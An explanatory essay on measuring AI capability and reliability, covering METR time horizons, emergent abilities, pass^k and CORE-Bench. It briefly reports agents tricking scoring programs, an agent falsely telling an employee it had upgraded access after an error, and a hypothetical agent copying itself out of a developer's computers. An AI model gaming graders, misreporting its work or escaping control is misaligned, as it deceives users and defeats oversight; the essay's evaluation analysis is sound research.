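If the metric is bounded, the gap between the frontier developer and the developer behind it always closes. Both scores rise towards the same limit, and the frontier developer's score gets there first and can't rise any further while the other catches up.

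If the metric is unbounded, the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

When compute grows exponentially as C = b^t·C₀, its logarithm is t·log b + log C₀. In the long run, this logarithm is about 1.8 times as large for the frontier developer as for the fixed-budget developer. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference of about 0.6, so a metric that grew like log log C would leave a permanent gap of fixed size. The number of nines grows like log C and task length roughly like C^α, both much faster than log log C, so the frontier developer's lead on these metrics keeps growing.

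The result for unbounded metrics requires the slope of P against log log C to eventually move in only one direction. This regularity condition excludes a metric that stays flat for a long time, rises by a point, and then stays flat for even longer. Such a metric could grow more slowly than log log C, but a one-point gap would reopen every time the frontier developer reached the next rise first.

Chess shows how one measure can flatten while a related one keeps growing. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If a human champion has strength 1, an engine with strength 1,000 beats the champion 99.9% of the time, and an engine with strength 1,000,000 does so 99.9999% of the time. The two engines get almost the same results against humans, but the stronger engine beats the weaker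 one in 99.9% of games.

A cheap smartphone can now beat any world champion at chess, so cheap systems match expensive ones on win rate against humans. Playing strength could keep rising with compute, at least in a game without draws. In chess, draws may limit how far one engine can outscore another.

### What this means for dangerous capabilities

Some harms become possible once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. If only the richest developers can build such a model today, many others will eventually be able to as hardware and methods improve. Restricting a rival's access to chips would delay this but not prevent it, as long as the rival still benefited from some of that progress. Safeguards that only the leading companies adopt would also delay the harm without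 preventing it.

Other harms grow with speed or scale. An attacker can do more damage by breaking into more computer systems or by getting around an active defence faster. For these harms, frontier models keep their lead and remain the most dangerous. But defenders may be using frontier models too, so a lasting lead does not by itself favour attackers.

The paper applies the same reasoning to AI misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves less often may still do more harm if each incident is worse. If the rate of misbehaviour halved every year while the harm from a typical incident tripled, expected harm would grow by 50% a year, even as the model's score on a safety test approached 100%.

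These results hold in the long run, but a gap that eventually closes can widen first. In the paper's stylised example, based on METR's original estimate that task length doubles every seven months, both developers' models start in March 2023 with about a 4% chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours. The frontier model's lead reaches about 47 percentage points in early 2028 and shrinks to about 8 by 2033. Anyone who looked only at the first five years would conclude that cheap models were falling steadily behind. The gap in task length widens throughout.

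Catching up would take longer if leading companies kept their best methods secret. Even a tiny lead can be decisive when the first to succeed gets all the benefit, as in a race to find and exploit a flaw.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The S-shaped accuracy curve also bears on whether dangerous abilities could arrive without warning. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

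*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that accuracy on three-digit addition, a well-known case, was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion. If every answer had four digits and errors were independent, accuracy per digit would have been about 32%, 53% and 95%. The last increase is still large, but the model is also thirteen times bigger, and the ability no longer seems to appear suddenly.

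Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent, and they did not claim that genuine jumps are impossible.

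Berti and colleagues doubt that counting wrong tokens is a good measure of arithmetic. A model that gives 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also think the cut-off for calling a BIG-Bench result emergent is too strict. Four successively larger models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, far below the required 100.

Du and colleagues found jumps that remained even with partial credit. They trained models of several sizes on the same data and tested them at intervals during training. On MMLU and three other tests, the models did no better than guessing until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the same turning point appeared when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the correct option.

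Chance may explain some of the suddenness. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting values. Near the size where an ability seemed to appear, some training runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size could easily see a sudden jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similarly abrupt and random changes during training, when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for a task. The largest model in that study had only 410 million parameters.

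Progress looks smoother across many models. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of more than 5,000 models on twelve benchmarks, in which none of the benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Averages can be smooth even when individual models change suddenly, because different models can change at different points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

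Partial credit can therefore give earlier warning of a dangerous ability when the apparent jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring. It helps much less when the model itself changes abruptly. A smooth fall in pretraining loss doesn't solve the problem either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes that researchers can predict that loss well from a model's scale, but have had much less success predicting particular abilities. If training runs acquire an ability by chance, one model's failure on a rule-out test is weak evidence about the next model, even one of the same size.

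## What does task length measure, and is it running out too?

Task length has no upper limit, but METR can measure it only with the tasks it has collected. By May 2026 the best models were finishing most of them, and METR began to warn that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. Six months later it published results from a harder set that includes much longer tasks. That let it measure the newest models, though at the current rate of progress the new set may not be hard enough for long.

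### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they work as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people finished in 2 hours and 8 hours, it would be the square root of 2 × 8, or 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it usually uses an expert's estimate. The tasks range from questions that take a second to projects that take more than 20 hours. A program marks each result as a success or a failure.

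An agent then attempts every task several times, within limits on tokens and time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, about a thousand in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length. For a task that takes a person time t:

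success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting program picks the values of h and β that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the time horizon at any other success rate p:

time horizon at p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.8. For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.8) is about 0.177, so the time horizon is about 2.1 hours. The constant failure rate from the previous section would give 3.9 hours.

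At a 99% success rate, the logistic formula gives a horizon of a little over two minutes, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that a sound estimate would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%, and its measured horizon at that level would be zero.

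### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent could run all night and still fail at something a person does in 20 minutes.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds on two-hour tasks overall, but its odds on individual tasks vary widely. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the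 same outcome, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. Someone with a particular job to hand over would therefore learn more from having the agent try it once or twice than from its time horizon.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so the contractors used for comparison start with no knowledge of the project. A task that takes them two hours might take someone who already knows the code a fraction of that time. A task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

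### From seven months to four

In March 2025, METR first reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa considers this trend more important than the figure for any one model. In January 2026, METR replaced the original task suite with a larger one, adding 73 tasks, removing 15, and revising 53 that had confusing instructions, scoring errors or similar problems.

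| | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or longer | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

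Both columns of the table cover the same models, but GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35%, mostly because METR had changed the tasks and results vary from run to run. Since the horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose, progress looked about 20% faster. METR considers the new suite better, but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different trend.

The larger suite also narrowed the margins of error, at least for a while. METR calculates a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of its tasks, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. The method is less reliable when an agent fails very few tasks. If an agent failed only 3 out of 228, a simple redraw would leave out all three about 5% of the time. That sample would contain no failures to show where success falls to 50%, so the estimate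 could be almost any large number. With ten failures, a redraw would almost never leave out all of them.

The upper end of the interval therefore stretches much further than the lower end. On the old suite, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. With more long tasks, it narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours. But by March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, close to the end of a suite with no task longer than 30 hours. METR added its warning about the 16-hour limit in May, when it published a result for Claude Mythos Preview.

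### The November 2026 update

For its next update, METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, now double about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold if they doubled every seven months. The best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

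The doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two recent rates from the previous suite, 4.3 months for the period since 2023 and 2.9 months for the period since 2024, so it does not by itself show that progress has sped up since January. Some coverage also overstated the horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeated a report that models could finish tasks of about a work week, but 27 hours is a little over three eight-hour days.

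Models did much worse where the work needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

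A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning is less useful when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a test that every design fails cannot show that improvement until at least one design succeeds.

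### A small suite and a choice of curves

METR's suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one-second questions to day-long projects, so a handful of them can change a model's result a lot. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

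Anthropic told METR that Opus 4.6 had not trained on the public tasks, which would have been the obvious explanation. Almost all of the effect came from a few public tasks about optimising machine learning code, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of that kind. Barry concludes that the result is probably noise from using a small suite. The result is a good reason to distrust the 12-hour figure, but most other models' horizons barely changed, so leaked tasks are unlikely to explain the overall trend.

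*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals are too wide to be useful over short periods. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released 15 months later and was clearly more capable. Kwa replies that the models attempt the same tasks, so chance affects their results in similar ways and the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. He agrees that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

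The estimated horizon also depends on the curve fitted to the data. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve can fit occasional failures on very easy tasks only by falling more gently, so those failures had pushed the point where it crossed 50% toward longer tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of these results still fall within METR's published intervals.

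Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans is the same increase in difficulty for an AI system. When they let the data determine the relationship, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Lewis raises the same problem for capability scores in general.

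The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability on the suite without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability at these tasks well, even in the range where minutes are a misleading unit. But difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time on tasks longer than a day.

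### How reliable are the human times?

METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks in its January suite. The gaps were worst among the long tasks, where it had measured human times for only 5 of 31. Kwa says that building tasks and timing people on them are both very expensive, and that METR did the minimum needed to establish a solid result.

Few other benchmarks give clear data on how long their tasks take people. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) checked about fifteen well-known tests of AI agents and found that only one, GAIA, reported clear human completion times for each level of difficulty. SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, three of the most widely used, reported none.

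The times METR does have are rough. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are probably too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. Barry estimates that correcting for this lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, but he cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

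Other errors make the horizons too short. METR ignores attempts in which a person gave up, although someone who fails after six hours has shown that the task may take longer than six hours. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included these attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28–47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

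The doubling time is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, even though a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The original task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks twofold, it would have counted one doubling too many, and the true doubling time over the whole period would be about 8% longer than its estimate.

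The same mistake matters far more over a short period. At 3.6 months per doubling, a year contains 3.3 doublings, and removing one would lengthen the doubling time to about 5.1 months. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with a similar warning about the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler points out that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because their times would be too short for a fair comparison with the easier tasks. Whether this happened can't be settled with the public data.

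### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, unlike most jobs, which also usually involve other people. The original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar divide inside AI companies. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or rebuilding existing software. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI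 scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR found that they were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. In some settings, the measure may not work at all. The price of a freelance software job should be a reasonable guide to the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success on such jobs, and Kwa does not know why.

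This means that nobody can tell from a 27-hour horizon which jobs AI could take over, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. The growth trend may apply to other fields better than the 27-hour figure does, since METR found broadly similar exponential growth in them, even where the horizons were much shorter.

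### Naam's comparison with company data

The day after METR's November update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenged the use of METR's trend. It compared the trend with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. For comparable models at an 80% success rate, the trend implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

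The longer horizons in this comparison come from an extrapolation that converts a model's ECI score into an estimated METR horizon, not from METR's own measurements. For the best models available on 1 September, this method gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts those estimates at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

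METR's November result was a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so the extrapolation appears to be well above METR's measurements, although the two can't be compared exactly because the tasks changed. With the slope of 0.8 used earlier, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of 4.8 hours. That is still 24 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a faulty extrapolation could explain much of the largest gap, but not all of it.

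Naam lists critics' replies that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with data, and that some internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the measured horizon. Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.8 on possible tasks, but that 15% of the tasks it receives, at every length, are impossible because of a missing file or a mistaken request. To succeed at 80% of all its tasks, it must succeed at about 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon falls from 2.1 hours to about 22 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

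People inside a company also give agents work that depends on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and unfinished code, so the two sets of data partly measure different things. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against using benchmark horizons to predict how much work a company can delegate, but it doesn't show that METR's estimates are wrong for the tasks METR uses.

The disagreement about growth rate is more important. If company horizons were always 30 times shorter but doubled just as often, forecasters could adjust for the difference. The internal figures would reach any given length about five doublings later, or 18 months at METR's current rate. But Naam reports that from June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and no fixed correction will work, though four months of data from one company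 can't show whether it will continue.

### How much longer can the tasks get?

In October, Nguyen and Fithian thought it would be difficult to extend METR's method beyond 30 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but if the best models' horizons, now at 27 hours, kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 54 hours by March 2027 and 167 hours, a full working month, by that September. On the original trend, they would have reached a working month in 2030.

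Timing people on month-long tasks would be expensive. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, four attempts at a single 167-hour task would cost about $67,000, and thirty such tasks would cost about $2 million, not counting failed attempts or task design. By the time the contractors had finished, the best models' horizon might have grown by another 20%. METR could instead rely on expert estimates, as it already did for most of its long tasks, but the results would depend even more on guesses about how long people would take.

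The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. People who work on a project for months usually consult colleagues and get feedback from a manager, while METR's tasks were designed for someone working alone. Kwa asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who receives normal supervision, or could do the whole job unsupervised. He sees no right answer, because the suite he was describing had no tasks that involved going back and forth with a person.

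METR already uses other kinds of evidence to assess the newest models. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) evaluated it and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on a strong result on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. Such evidence can help rank two models, but it does not show the time horizon of either.

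## When does consistency matter more than a single success?

An agent succeeds half the time on tasks at its 50% time horizon. Those odds are fine for a programmer who can run the agent five times and keep a version that passes the tests, but useless to a company that wants an agent to pay 1,000 invoices overnight. Even if each invoice were a task at the agent's 80% time horizon, the agent would get about 200 of the invoices wrong.

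### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has a probability p of completing a particular task and attempts it k times. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds on the next, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds eight times in a row only about 43% of the time. One that succeeds 5% of the time gets at least one success in twenty tries about 64% of the time.

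These formulas apply to a single task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that putting a benchmark's average success rate into them generally gives the wrong answer. An agent that averages 50% might have an even chance on every task, in which case its pass^8 is 0.4% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. It might instead always complete half the tasks and never complete the rest, in which case both figures are 50%. Evaluators have to calculate the figure for each task and then take the average.

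They also have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c runs out of n, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, which tends to be too high because it can count the same successful run more than once.

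Running each task more times is no substitute for testing more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave the average success rate a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3.

### Repeated runs from 2024 to 2026

Pass@k became popular for code generation, where a program can test every attempt and throw away the failures. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where each customer needs the right result. In its test, an agent talks to a customer played by another language model, follows a company's policy and changes records in a database. A program then compares the final database with the correct one.

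GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 (the chance of completing the same task on all eight attempts) was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o was evidently reliable on some tasks and was inconsistent or usually failed on others.

In the largest of the newer tests, *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks but every time on only 10.9%. The choice of measure also changed the ranking. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts but second on pass^20, which counts only success on all 20 attempts. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools in several steps,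 found a sizeable drop over just three attempts.

| Test | Model | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (8 attempts) |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 attempts) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 attempts) |
| E-Bench | Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 58.8% (3 attempts) |

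Scores sometimes drop only slightly when a model must succeed every time. On the 467 tasks of *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which require long chains of software commands, the best models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when they had to succeed in all five attempts than on a single attempt. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 26.3 points lower. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of game programming, the success rate was about 31 points lower when models had to succeed in all five attempts rather than at least one, but their ranking was similar to that on single attempts. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that of 24 tasks passed at least once in repeated runs, only 12 were passed every time.

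### The parts of reliability

An agent can also be unreliable in ways that repeating the same task will not reveal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measured four parts of reliability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each task five times, using 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but 24 were removed after other researchers found errors in them.

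Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time it attempts a task. For a task with success rate p, the score for getting the same result is (2p − 1)². This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

To test robustness, the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the names and formats of data, and reworded instructions. An agent that can handle "Cancel my flight" should also be able to handle "I no longer need my seat on that plane".

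An agent's confidence should also indicate when it is likely to fail. After each task, the researchers had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They checked whether its confidence matched its success rate and whether it was higher for successes than for failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence passes the first check, but its ratings don't help identify which tasks it failed.

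The last part is how much damage errors do. The researchers calculated this from how often an agent broke a rule and how serious the violations were. They left it out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds how well a system can recover from errors (recoverability) and how well people can control it (governability).

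### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools and reformatted data well, and newer ones broke fewer rules and predicted their overall success rate more accurately. But results still varied from run to run, some models did worse when instructions were reworded, and on GAIA newer models were no better at recognising which tasks they had failed.

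This looks worse on the consistency score than it would to someone who just wants the work done. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0, although it has improved. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps partly because they failed the same tasks every time. The score is designed to separate reliability from accuracy. Pass^k combines the two, and the best models seem to have improved on that measure. GPT-4o completed about a quarter of its tasks eight times out of eight in 2024, and Opus 5 completed nearly half of its tasks 20 times out of 20 in 2026, though the tests were different.

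Two agents that are both right 80% of the time can differ greatly in usefulness. If one always fails on refunds to foreign cards, a company can send those to a person, but if the other fails on a different fifth of the requests each day, someone has to check everything. A model that never fails is perfectly consistent, so consistency may not need separate attention as accuracy improves. The small losses of the best models on APIFlow-Bench give this some support. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accepts this for perfect accuracy, but says current agents are far from it on realistic work.

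### CORE-Bench after saturation

Repeated runs can also provide more information from a benchmark whose accuracy scores no longer distinguish models. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied CORE-Bench Hard, which gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce specific results. The benchmark's makers had tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness called CORE-Agent. Researcher Nicholas Carlini then got much better results with a different harness, Claude Code, especially after correcting a few grading errors. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported these results.

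Nadgir and colleagues went through the logs of strong agents and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks, including wrong answer keys and unsolvable questions. Twenty tasks also allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that already contained it. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these flaws. The researchers repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones to make version 1.1, which has 39 tasks. It was saturated from the start, with one agent scoring 100% and several others failing only one task.

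High scores might have meant only that developers had tuned their agents to this kind of paper. To test this, the researchers wrote 19 tasks unlike those in the original test (out-of-distribution tasks). Seventeen came from engineering, physics and economics, which the original did not cover. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100%, so their skill largely carried over. But with so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score extends down to 83%, so a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed.

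The choice of harness strongly affected the results. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning setting. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and a third harness, OpenCode, but its results differed between them on 12 of the 39 tasks. Neither model solved all 39 tasks in any single harness, but each solved every task in at least one. A safety tester who had tried GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have badly underestimated it.

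The saturated test was also still useful for studying reliability and efficiency. The researchers ran five agents five more times each and found that the more accurate ones were also more consistent, though five agents is a small sample. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. They became less confident when more of their commands failed, even though failed commands were unrelated to whether they eventually succeeded. None was clearly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On τ-bench, agents had been severely overconfident, so a company can't assume that an agent's stated confidence means the same thing in a different kind of work. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% score of GPT-5.4 on high reasoning and cost about 60% less.

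The study ended with a small randomised trial of uplift. Five of its authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers. Each made five attempts alone and five with GPT-5.4. The solo attempts took 2.11 times as long as the assisted ones. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 solo attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did everything after a person had started it.

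The participants knew when they had help, and as authors they may have had expectations about the result. The trial measured speed but not correctness, because nobody had independently verified the answers. It is good evidence that agents can save trained people time on this work, but it can't show whether agents would let novices do something they couldn't do before.

### Misuse and unsupervised work

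A high failure rate gives little reassurance about misuse, because someone who wants to misuse a model may need it to work only once. Suppose an agent finds a working attack on a program in 5% of its attempts. An attacker can test each attempt on a private copy of the program and discard the failures. The first success takes 20 attempts on average, and 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one.

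Milletarì and Kundu point out that zero successes in a limited number of runs does not mean the chance of success is zero. If the true rate is 1%, there is an 82% chance that 20 test runs will all fail, but an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. A test meant to rule out misuse is much more convincing if testers make about as many attempts as a determined attacker could.

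Low reliability limits what an agent can do unsupervised. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a good assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but unacceptable when it works alone. Even an agent that processes payments with 99% reliability would get 10 in every 1,000 wrong.

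The same limit can apply to harm an AI system might cause on its own initiative. An agent that tried to copy itself out of a developer's computers might have to complete dozens of steps without making a mistake that gave it away. A low pass^k would be some reassurance if people were watching for such mistakes.

### When retries are costly or detectable

An attacker's advantage shrinks if failed attempts attract attention. Suppose each failure has a probability d of being noticed, and the attacker is then stopped. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of succeeding before being caught is:

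p / (p + (1 − p)·d)

| Success rate per attempt (p) | 1% of failures noticed | 10% noticed | 50% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If defenders notice half of all failures, an attacker using an agent that succeeds 5% of the time will probably be caught, so the attacker needs a reliable agent almost as much as the company paying invoices does. This defence is weaker if the attacker can practise on a copy of the target, because then only the final attempt has to work first time.

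The formula also describes imperfect checking. If d is the chance that a check accepts a failed attempt, and the check accepts every real success, the formula gives the chance that the first accepted attempt worked. When an agent succeeds 5% of the time and a novice mistakes 10% of its failures for successes, the first attempt the novice accepts would be a real success only 34% of the time. The agent's own report may not help. In one run that Li and colleagues describe, an agent tried to upgrade an employee's access to a program, received an error message, and told the employee that it had made the change.

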